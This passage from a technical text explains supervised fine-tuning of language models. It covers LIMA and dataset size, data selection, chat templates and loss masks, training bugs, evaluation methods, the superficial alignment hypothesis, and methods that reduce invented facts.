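Two months after Alpaca, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a group led by Meta researchers, argued in *LIMA* that 52,000 examples were far more than necessary. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style. From Stack Exchange, for example, they took highly rated answers and dropped any that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers.

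Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They preferred it to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. They rated its responses as good as GPT-4's or better 43 per cent of the time, and preferred GPT-4's the other 57 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues then used a smaller LLaMA to test which properties of the training data mattered. Training on filtered Stack Exchange answers instead of unfiltered ones raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many filtered answers brought no improvement. They concluded that variety and quality matter more than quantity, and that models gain almost all their knowledge in pretraining. But the quantity test used only Stack Exchange data, so it shows that adding more examples of the same kind stops helping, whereas developers who add millions of examples are usually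 adding new kinds of task.

With no conversations in its training data, LIMA failed in 15 of 42 turns of test conversations. After the researchers added just 30 conversations to the training data, a new version failed in 1 of 46 turns. The original 1,000 examples included 13 prompts with some toxicity or malice, and LIMA responded safely to only six of ten malicious test prompts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that the effort of writing such careful examples is hard to scale up.

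Later evidence supports using small datasets, but not LIMA's in particular. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models and ten datasets. With 1,000 examples from each dataset, Alpaca and another synthetic dataset, UltraChat, generally improved results across benchmarks. LIMA's carefully chosen examples did not do substantially better than those two, and FLAN made most results worse. Training on 20,000 examples was not consistently better than training on 1,000.

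The best predictor of improvement was the perplexity of the training data, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁)),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token in turn. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Datasets with lower perplexity for the base model tended to produce larger gains. Perplexity predicted gains better than the length of the examples or their similarity in topic to the test. This may help to explain why Alpaca did well, since a model's plain, regular prose is probably easier for another model to predict than forum posts are.

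The finding is a correlation across only ten datasets, and all the models had roughly 7 billion parameters. It also doesn't imply that models should be trained only on easy text, because a model has little to learn from text it can already predict perfectly.

Developers have moved to much larger datasets. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes SFT on 22.2 million examples with 40.8 billion tokens, about 54,000 times as many as the roughly 750,000 in LIMA's training data. A quarter of the Jais 3 mixture repeats midtraining data, and the developers drew the mixture from a pool in which reasoning makes up about half of the response tokens. Such a dataset has a different purpose from LIMA's. A few thousand good examples seem to be enough to make a base model answer everyday questions in a helpful tone, but none of these experiments shows that they are enough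 to teach long mathematical reasoning or tool use.

Imitation also has limits at the larger scale. Once Olmo 3 Think had finished SFT, Ettinger and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on responses from the strong Qwen3 32B made it worse. The same responses did help in preference training, where the model could learn from the difference between each one and a much poorer response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

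### Choosing from a large pool

If a small, good dataset can match a large one, a developer might save money by selecting the best of the existing data. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews automatic methods for doing this. An earlier version of the survey (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods by what scores the data: a formula combining simple measures such as length and perplexity, the model the developer will train, a stronger model such as ChatGPT, or a small specialised model such as a reward model.

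AlpaGasus used a stronger model, ChatGPT, to grade every Alpaca example and kept about 9,000 of the 52,000. Instruction-Following Difficulty instead scores examples with the model itself. It computes the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with and without the instruction in front, and divides the first by the second. If the average is −0.5 with the instruction and −2 without it, the ratio is 0.25, and the instruction has made the answer easy to predict. A ratio near 1 means the instruction barely helped, so the model still has something to learn from the example.

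The survey compares results using the score 1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons, where 1 means a draw with a model trained on the full dataset. LLaMA scored 1.04 after training on the 5 per cent of Alpaca selected using the difficulty method, 0.9 after training on a random 5 per cent, and 1.07 with AlpaGasus's selection. Both selection methods gave small gains in quality with far less data, which suggests that much of Alpaca was useless or harmful. The survey warns that the methods are hard to rank because researchers test them in different ways, and that scoring hundreds of thousands of examples with a large model is slow and expensive.

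The advantage mostly disappeared under wider testing. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tried popular methods on various datasets, sizes and benchmarks, and found that they often failed to beat random selection consistently. Choosing the data could also cost more than training on all of it. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested methods that do not rely on an outside model on two datasets with millions of examples. Nearly all struggled to do significantly better than random selection, and variety in the data mattered more than the quality of individual examples. A random sample of a large pool is already varied, while a scoring rule may pick thousands of examples that are good in the same way. Filtering by length, a simple rule, did help reliably.

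Developers still score their data, but they don't always use the scores to filter it. *CausalMix* (2026) describes a public collection of nearly 25 million examples from 63 datasets, with 30 scores for each example. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that the developers of a family of Portuguese models filtered specialised categories, such as mathematics and translation, to keep only examples with a quality score of at least 4.5. They kept everything in the general category, which made up 80 per cent of the tokens.

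### Inherited faults and licence terms

A model that learns from another model's responses can pick up that model's mistakes, and it can learn to sound knowledgeable without acquiring the knowledge. Alpaca confidently named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca made things up often, even compared with text-davinci-003, the model it learned from, so copied mistakes cannot fully explain Alpaca's errors.

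A model trained on another model's responses easily picks up their style. Alpaca's answers were shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were short. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the predecessor of Olmo 3, links synthetic examples that mentioned a date cutoff to the model's habits of inventing cutoff dates for its own knowledge and beginning responses with "As an AI language model". The developers removed such examples from a later version of the dataset. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also removed reasoning with too many Chinese characters or with Chinese political values, which could easily have come from the Chinese models that wrote much of the data. Such filters catch only the habits that developers have noticed and can describe.

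Synthetic prompts tend to be less varied than their number suggests. *ALMA* (2024) used 5,000 seed prompts and a base model to produce 100 million unique prompts, but common requests dominated and unusual ones were scarce. The prompts were therefore sorted into a million clusters, and each round of training drew at most one prompt per cluster. This gave rare requests the same chance of being chosen as popular ones, but it could not add kinds of request that the model had never generated. Wang and colleagues expected self-generated data to help least with uncommon and creative requests, and feared that repeated rounds of generation would amplify the model's stereotypes.

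The licence terms of the model that writes the responses may also restrict what a developer can do with the data. Alpaca was for academic research only, partly because LLaMA had a non-commercial licence and partly because of the OpenAI terms on competing models that also led Databricks to write its own data. Responses from models with permissive licences avoid the problem, but developers of open models have also used other models. Ettinger and colleagues dropped data with non-commercial or unclear licences but used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to replace older responses in the Instruct dataset and GPT-5 to produce examples of web searches.

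## Formatting the pairs and running the training

A finished dataset is a file of prompts and responses. Before training, software has to turn each pair into a single sequence of tokens, mark the tokens the model should learn to produce, and group the sequences into batches. Mistakes here often go unnoticed because training still finishes normally and only the resulting model is worse.

### The chat template

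A base model reads one continuous stream of tokens, and nothing in that stream shows who wrote what. A chat template adds this information by wrapping each message in reserved tokens. The template starts with a system turn, which holds the developer's standing instructions, such as to answer briefly. A user turn then holds the question, for example "What is the capital of Norway?", and an assistant turn holds the response, "Oslo." Each turn consists of an opening marker, a role label, the text and a closing marker.

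When someone uses the finished model, the software writes the same sequence up to the start of the assistant turn, and the model continues the transcript from there.

The model must be trained to predict the marker that closes the assistant's turn, because the software stops generating when the model produces it. A model that never learned to produce the marker will keep writing after its answer, perhaps repeating itself or writing the user's next question.

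Some templates also control whether the model reasons before it answers. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a 106-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained from an open base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base. Its template labels the system, user and assistant roles, marks where turns begin and end, and puts requests to use tools inside tags. It also adds a token that starts the reasoning, so the model always reasons first and users cannot turn this off. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model in which reasoning is optional. If the assistant's turn begins with an empty pair of reasoning tags, the model answers directly. A base model doesn't treat empty tags as an instruction to answer directly, so it has to learn this convention from training examples that use it.

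### The loss and the loss mask

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Let *x* be everything before the response, and *y*₁ … *y*_T the tokens of the response, including the end-of-turn marker. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token:

loss = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁).

Suppose that the response in the example has three tokens, and that training changes their probabilities as follows.

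| Response token | Probability before | −log | Probability after | −log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Full stop | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| End-of-turn marker | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Average | | 0.80 | | 0.26 |

Two-thirds of the initial loss comes from the end-of-turn marker, to which a base model assigns a low probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and in this example training lowers the perplexity from 2.2 to 1.3.

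The model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones, so the software can score every position in the response at once. The software then computes a gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change with each parameter. In the simplest method, the new value of a parameter is its old value minus the gradient times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a gradient of 2, a parameter of 0.03 becomes 0.02998. Most developers use optimisers such as Adam, which also adjust the size of each step using recent gradients. With either method, a single update barely changes the model, and training consists of thousands of updates.

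The system and user turns stay in the sequence as context, but a loss mask leaves their tokens out of the average loss. Software commonly does this by giving those positions the label −100, which the loss function skips. In a conversation that involves tools, the mask should usually cover the tools' output too. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes masking this output while counting the tokens the model writes to call the tools. Without this masking, training would teach the model to write search results or program output itself.

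Masking can remove most of the data from the loss. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Evon, Gnani.AI's model for English and eight Indian languages. In a sample of 524,288 positions from Evon's training sequences, 18.2 per cent counted towards the loss. At that rate, the model learned directly from only about 15 billion of the roughly 80 billion positions processed in the last stage of fine-tuning.

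Masking the prompt is common, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, gave prompt tokens various weights between 0, which masks them, and 1, which counts them the same as response tokens. When the training responses were short, weights of 0.01 to 0.5 worked better for multiple-choice questions and short answers, and weights near 1 worked better for long answers. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) compares two runs that differed only in whether the prompts were masked. The average score was 38.7 with masking and 39.4 without it, and the gap grew to about two points when English and French were excluded. Counting the prompt gives the model more tokens to learn from, which is useful when the responses are short or the model is weak in the language. Neither reason applies when a one-line question is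 followed by 10,000 tokens of reasoning in English.

### Long responses and short ones

When a batch contains several responses, the developer has to choose how to average the loss. Averaging over all tokens gives a 1,000-token response a hundred times the influence of a 10-token one. Averaging within each response first, and then across responses, gives the two equal influence, but each token in the short response then counts a hundred times as much as a token in the long one. Averaging over all tokens suits a developer who mainly wants good reasoning, but it can leave brief answers, including short refusals, with very little influence on training.

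In the first phase of INTELLECT-3's fine-tuning, general chat and instruction following supplied about 17 per cent of the examples but only 4 per cent of the tokens, because the mathematics and programming examples contain long reasoning. A developer who counts only examples will overestimate how much chat the model learns from.

According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers of Bielik, a Polish model, adjusted the learning rate for each batch so that instructions would have a consistent influence regardless of length. They multiplied the rate by the square root of the ratio of the batch's token count to a baseline count, so a batch with four times as many tokens got twice the rate.

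Developers have also changed the weighting by accident. A batch is often too large for a processor's memory, so the software splits it into mini-batches and combines the results. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that several popular training programs averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. A mini-batch with 10 response tokens then gets the same weight as one with 1,000, so a token's influence depends on which examples share its mini-batch. The method comes from pretraining, where it does no harm because every mini-batch has the same number of tokens. Correcting the error raised a model's average score on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 49.1.

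### Packing

Processors work fastest on sequences of equal length, but conversations vary from a few dozen tokens to more than 100,000. Padding evens out the lengths by adding meaningless tokens to the short sequences, which wastes computation. Packing instead joins several conversations into one long sequence. Yang and colleagues packed their examples into sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. Raj and colleagues fitted 15.2 million documents into about 703,000 sequences of 131,072 tokens, an average of nearly 22 in each, and left almost no empty space.

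Packing can cause two problems. A model normally uses everything earlier in the sequence when it predicts a token, so it could use a conversation about tax law to answer a recipe question packed after it. IQuest-Q1 prevented this with an attention mask, which stops the model from using tokens that belong to other examples. Packing can also split a conversation at the end of a sequence, which leaves an answer without its question. *Jais 3* first removed any conversation too long to fit in a sequence, then used a packer that places each remaining conversation whole in the best-fitting space.

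### Learning rate and number of epochs

A learning rate that is too high can damage what the model learned in pretraining, and one that is too low keeps it from fully learning the behaviour in the examples. Developers usually start the rate near zero, raise it over the first few hundred updates, then lower it gradually for the rest of the run. Yang and colleagues raised it over 200 updates and then lowered it to a tenth of its peak.

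The table compares their settings with those for both phases of INTELLECT-3, the last stage of Evon, and a small web-browsing agent described in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026).

| Training run | Longest sequence, in tokens | Tokens per update | Peak learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3, general phase | 65,000 | 33 million | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
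| INTELLECT-3, agent phase | 98,000 | – | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 256,000 | about 16 million | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | best at about 1.5 |
| Evon, last stage | 131,072 | up to 34 million | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | under 2 |
| Web agent, 9 billion parameters | 8,192 | up to 0.26 million | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |

INTELLECT-3's general phase covered conversation and reasoning. Its agent phase added software engineering and tool use, and extended the model's context length. The learning rate printed for the agent phase is a thousand times lower than for the general phase, which could be a misprint. Other large runs use settings similar to those of the general phase. For example, *Motif 3* (2026) reports batches of 33 million tokens and a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. But rates are hard to compare across projects, because INTELLECT-3 used an optimiser called Muon, which takes different steps from Adam at the same nominal rate.

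Poor settings can lower a model's score as much as a serious bug. Limozin and colleagues repeated another group's fine-tuning with that group's settings and got an average score of 48.3, compared with 53.8 under their own settings. The other group's settings included a learning rate a tenth as high and batches twice as large. Because several settings differed, the whole gap can't be attributed to the learning rate.

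Most recent developers train for only a few epochs, or passes through the data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports two epochs for Olmo 3 and two or three for DeepSeek-R1, far fewer than InstructGPT's 16. Its experiments suggest that more repetition can help when data is scarce. Each training run made 51,200 updates, with one example per update, but the number of distinct reasoning examples varied between runs. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model averaged 17 per cent on three hard mathematics and science tests after one pass through 51,200 examples, and 39 per cent after 32 passes through 1,600 examples.

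As with InstructGPT, loss on held-out examples rose while the answers improved, so the usual sign of overfitting was misleading. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the models learning to finish their answers. After one epoch, they finished only 24 per cent of their answers within the length limit, compared with about 89 per cent after 32 epochs. Training on responses with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. The models apparently learned more about how to carry long reasoning through to an answer than about mathematics.

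Repetition eventually did harm. The smaller Qwen3-4B peaked at 29 per cent after eight epochs and fell to 12 per cent after 128. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping once the model correctly predicts almost every token of its training examples, since further epochs stopped helping at around that point. Their result is compatible with the 1.5 epochs that worked best for Nemotron-Cascade 2. That model trained for 33,000 updates of about 16 million tokens each, so it got plenty of training in finishing answers without dozens of passes over the same examples.

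### Full fine-tuning or low-rank adapters

In full fine-tuning, every parameter of the model can change. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA trains a matrix *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and a matrix *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is small. The model then uses

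*W* + *BA*

in place of *W*, usually with a scaling factor on *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million parameters. With *r* = 16, *A* and *B* together have about 131,000, or 0.8 per cent as many.

LoRA mainly saves memory. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter it trains. At four bytes each, these take up 32 gigabytes for a 4-billion-parameter model, on top of the model itself and its gradients. With LoRA, only the adapter needs averages and gradients. The adapter is also a small file, so a developer can keep one base model and a separate adapter for each task, and can remove the adapter to recover the original model.

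This method is less flexible than full fine-tuning, because the product *BA* can represent only a restricted set of changes to *W*. A small *r* is probably enough to teach a tone, a format or one narrow task, but is more likely to fall short on millions of varied examples. *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026) describes a typical use, in which the developers made a shopping agent by training adapters on Qwen3-4B for one epoch. They tried three learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out examples. Full fine-tuning makes more sense for a company that is building a general assistant and already has the hardware. Prime Intellect, for example, trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 processors.

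### Faults and how they show

A template fault means that a model is trained on one format and used with another. The developers of the shopping agent found that, for the same text, a standard tool and the software that had exported their training conversations produced sequences that differed by about 20 tokens, which nobody would notice by reading the answers. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of a similar mismatch. Their training template kept the reasoning written since the user's latest message and dropped anything older. The official software for a customer-service benchmark removed all earlier reasoning, which lowered the model's scores by three to five points. A developer who didn't know about the difference would have concluded that the model was worse.

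Lost end markers are easier to spot, because the model doesn't stop generating text. The usual cause is using the end marker as the padding token, as many developers did. The mask that leaves padding out of the loss then leaves out the genuine end markers too. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) warns against this and recommends a separate padding token. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports the same fault in TRL, a popular training library whose examples used one token for both purposes. The library's maintainers have since fixed it.

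A model can also fail to stop because of a wrong setting. Some developers train a model to end its turns with one marker but release it with a settings file that names another, left over from pretraining. The model produces the right marker, but the software keeps generating past it. Correcting the file fixes this, whereas a model that never learned its end marker needs more training.

Mask faults are harder to find. If the mask fails to cover the prompts, the model also trains on writing users' messages, and the reported loss averages two different kinds of text. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes a system that automatically speeds up training runs, whose developers planted faults to test its checks. Comparing each prediction with the wrong neighbouring token raised the loss by at least 190 per cent, and the system rejected the run. Shifting the loss mask by one token changed the loss by only 2 per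 cent, about as much as it varied between sound runs, and the system missed the fault. Even a one-token shift can remove the end marker from the loss. The reliable check is to print a few formatted examples, with the tokens that count towards the loss highlighted, and read them. Measuring the share of tokens that count, as Raj and colleagues did, would also expose a missing mask.

A fault in the optimiser can go unnoticed for much longer. Limozin and colleagues traced one to DeepSpeed, a library that many training programs use. When a developer split batches into mini-batches and kept the optimiser's data in ordinary memory to save space on the graphics processors, only the first mini-batch affected the update. The bug had been there since September 2024. Fixing it raised their model's average from 48.3 to 53.4, and fixing the averaging error as well raised it to 54.0. The clearest sign of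 the bug was that the gradients were much smaller than in an independent training program running the same job.

This bug also misled researchers. Several papers had reported that mixing supervised and reinforcement learning worked better than supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning, but some had compared their methods with supervised models weakened by the bug. In corrected runs, the sequential method averaged 57.0 on mathematics tests, ahead of 53.2 for the best mixed method. Earlier researchers had also used a simplified prompt for Llama 3.1 8B because it seemed unable to follow the full one, but it did so without trouble after correct fine-tuning.

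After two stages of supervised fine-tuning, Evon's developers continued training on data affected by what Raj and colleagues call "data-point splitting", which suggests that the software had cut single examples apart. They discarded that continuation, rebuilt the training set with about 15.2 million examples and trained on it for a first epoch. Evon sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, and late in that epoch a measure of how unevenly it was using them had risen. Because the developers had saved copies of the model throughout training, they could respond by going back to the one from update 2,000 and starting the second epoch from there.

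## Checking what the training changed

The loss on held-out examples can rise even as a tuned model's responses improve, so developers judge the model by what it writes, though every method of doing this misses some problems.

### Ways to judge a tuned model

The most direct method is to show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. This works for stories, advice and other requests with no single right answer. But people easily notice tone and layout, while they often can't tell whether a date or a line of code is correct. To save time, developers often replace the people with a reward model, which probably has the same weakness.

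In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, for example, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba base model, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. They also trained fresh copies of the model on other datasets. The last column of the table shows a reward model's average score for the models' responses to open-ended requests.

| Training data | Competition mathematics (AIME24) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Checkable instructions (IFEval) | Reward-model score |
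|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 0.53 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 68.9% | 1.42 |
| The same, with the reasoning removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 71.7% | 2.11 |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 61.3% | 1.36 |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 52.8% | −0.45 |

The model trained without the reasoning got the highest score from the reward model but solved about a quarter as many competition problems as the model trained with the reasoning.

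Instruction-following tests don't use a judge. IFEval, a widely used one, sets constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. The program doesn't check whether the response makes sense, so a model can pass without understanding much. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 26.6 per cent on IFEval for a copy of Olmo 3 7B that started from random parameters, with no pretraining. The best score for such a copy on school mathematics problems was 1.1 per cent.

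The two main kinds of factual test use multiple-choice questions and longer responses. TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, but recognising a true statement is easier than writing a page of them. For longer responses, FActScore splits the text into single claims, looks for evidence on each and reports the share that the evidence supports. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that counts a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused every question would score 100 per cent. The share of supported claims also does not measure how much the user learned.

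On any test, comparing a tuned model with its base model is fairer if the base model gets a prompt that explains the task and includes a few worked examples. Without one, a base model may fail a mathematics test only because it continues the problem sheet instead of answering, and fine-tuning then gets credit for an ability the base model already had. Even the fairer comparison may still underestimate the base model, because nobody can be sure of having found the best prompt. It also ignores convenience, since the prompt takes up space in every request and may become less effective over a long conversation.

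### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning adds beyond drawing out what is already in the model. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which format and style to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means training a model to respond as users want.

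The original evidence came from LIMA's 1,000 examples. More evidence comes from comparing the probabilities that a base model and its tuned version give to each token of a response. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found these probabilities shift mainly for stylistic tokens, such as openers and connecting phrases, while the content stays much the same. This is what one would expect if tuning changed the style of an answer but not the model's knowledge.

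The hypothesis seems to fit some behaviours better than others. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adapted only a base model's last step, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. This was enough to make the output safe and non-toxic, but the model remained well behind the fully tuned model on mathematics and TruthfulQA.

The main evidence against the hypothesis is that many scores keep rising with more data. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families and found that performance followed a power law in the number of examples, so improvement slows but doesn't stop. They also found that suitable post-training made models much better at using new knowledge to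 answer questions that require several facts.

Zhou and colleagues mostly asked people which response they preferred, and a model can learn to answer in a pleasing way from a few hundred examples. Raghavendra and colleagues used tests with right answers. Neither result refutes the other unless someone first defines what counts as knowledge or an ability.

### Counting the bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to settle the definition by asking how much information someone must add to a model before it does a task well. For a task *T*, a target score *δ* and a model with parameters *θ*, they define the task's complexity as

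C(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) = the length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least *δ* on *T*.

The hypothesis is that many tasks that would require a very long program without a pretrained model require only a short one with it.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones and treated their lengths as upper bounds. Some programs held a prompt, some held training examples along with code to fine-tune on them, and some held a LoRA adapter. The researchers used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples. A token to which the model gives probability *p* then takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and predictable text takes very few bits.

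The three base models, SmolLM3 3B and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, initially scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs barely improved on that. For translation from English to French, a 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. On IFEval, the models needed programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores.

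The researchers also compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score, which is roughly the size of a whole new set of parameters. Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly helped either model. On this account, pretraining makes good performance possible, and post-training shortens the program needed to achieve it. But post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent, which suggests that it did more than make an existing ability easier to reach. Both models' post-training data also included the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the effect.

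This version of the hypothesis is consistent with the finding of Raghavendra and colleagues, since a short program could achieve most of the score even if the last few points need any amount of further data. It is also consistent with the result about mathematics in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted only the output step of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate, so that method's failure is little evidence about what other small changes could do. However, because the definition doesn't specify how short a program or how high a score must be, it is hard to say what result would count against the hypothesis. For a developer, a good prompt or a small dataset is worth trying first, and more data is still worth buying when the last ten points matter.

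### What changes inside the model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers that represents the token. Zhao and colleagues compared these lists in the base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between the two versions of the largest model stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, the parameters in the last layers also changed most. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

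Training only the last layers worked badly. The researchers restricted LoRA adapters to different parts of each model while keeping the number of trainable parameters about the same. On GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5 per cent when they trained only the last fifth of the layers, against 19 per cent when they trained all of them. OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5 per cent when they trained one fifth of the layers, near the middle, and 28 per cent when they trained all of them.

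Zhao and colleagues suggest that new information overwrites old information in the last layers but combines with it in the middle ones. They tried to test this by swapping blocks of layers between the base and tuned models, but the results are inconclusive. In the example they give, the swaps changed a general knowledge test score by 0.001 to 0.003. The adapter experiments do show that the layers that change most aren't necessarily the best ones to train.

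*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine the changes in finer detail. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that rewrites a layer's list of numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something a person can describe, such as computer code or polite greetings. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling tools. The raw lists barely changed. After the logical inference training, the old and new lists at layer 22 of 26 had a similarity of 0.960, equivalent to an angle of 16 degrees between them. The similarity between the old and new features was only 0.557, or 56 degrees.

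Some of the disturbed features were unrelated to the task. Features for computer code made up 40 per cent of those that switched on or off most at layer 22 after the logical inference training, and 25 per cent after the mathematics training. Fine-tuning on one narrow task may therefore disturb others, though Chopra didn't test whether the model became worse at programming. The dictionary also came from the model before fine-tuning, so some of the apparent change may be due to the dictionary no longer fitting the model.

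Chopra's claim about safety is weaker. Refusal training was the only task that disturbed more features in an early layer (30) than in a late one (10), and Chopra concludes that safety training may work differently from other training. But the method collects ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the difference is three directions against one. A difference that small, in a single small model that had already been instruction-tuned, can't support a general conclusion.

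### Why unfamiliar facts teach a model to invent

Suppose a demonstration answers a question about an obscure botanist by stating that she was born in Ghent in 1871. If the base model learned this in pretraining, the example teaches it to give facts it has already learned. If not, training still rewards it for producing a town and a year. A model usually needs to see a fact many times to learn it, and fine-tuning may show it only a few times. But the model can easily learn from many such examples to answer questions about people confidently with a place and a date, so it supplies a plausible town and year even for someone it has learned nothing about.

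As a remedy, Becker and colleagues tested removing from the training responses whatever the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, doesn't know. They used 3,468 English prompts and responses from OpenAssistant, the volunteer dataset. In their main method, Recall Rewrite, GPT-5-mini broke each response into claims and wrote five questions about every claim that depended on knowledge. The base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the response without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left. About 79 per cent of the knowledge-dependent claims remained.

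The study compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning and three other methods. FLAME replaces the responses to factual questions with the base model's own. Evidence Rewrite does the same but keeps only claims that Wikipedia supports. UNITcut keeps the original responses and deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. In the tests, each tuned model answered questions about 500 varied subjects (WildHalu) and wrote biographies of 500 people.

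| Method | WildHalu: refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | Biographies: refusals | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| UNITcut | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

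FLAME probably failed because a base model also makes up facts, and training on its responses reinforces those errors. Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but it refused half the biographies. Based on the figures, its unsupported claims in biographies fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while its supported claims fell by about 2,500. That trade-off suits a medical reference tool better than a brainstorming assistant.

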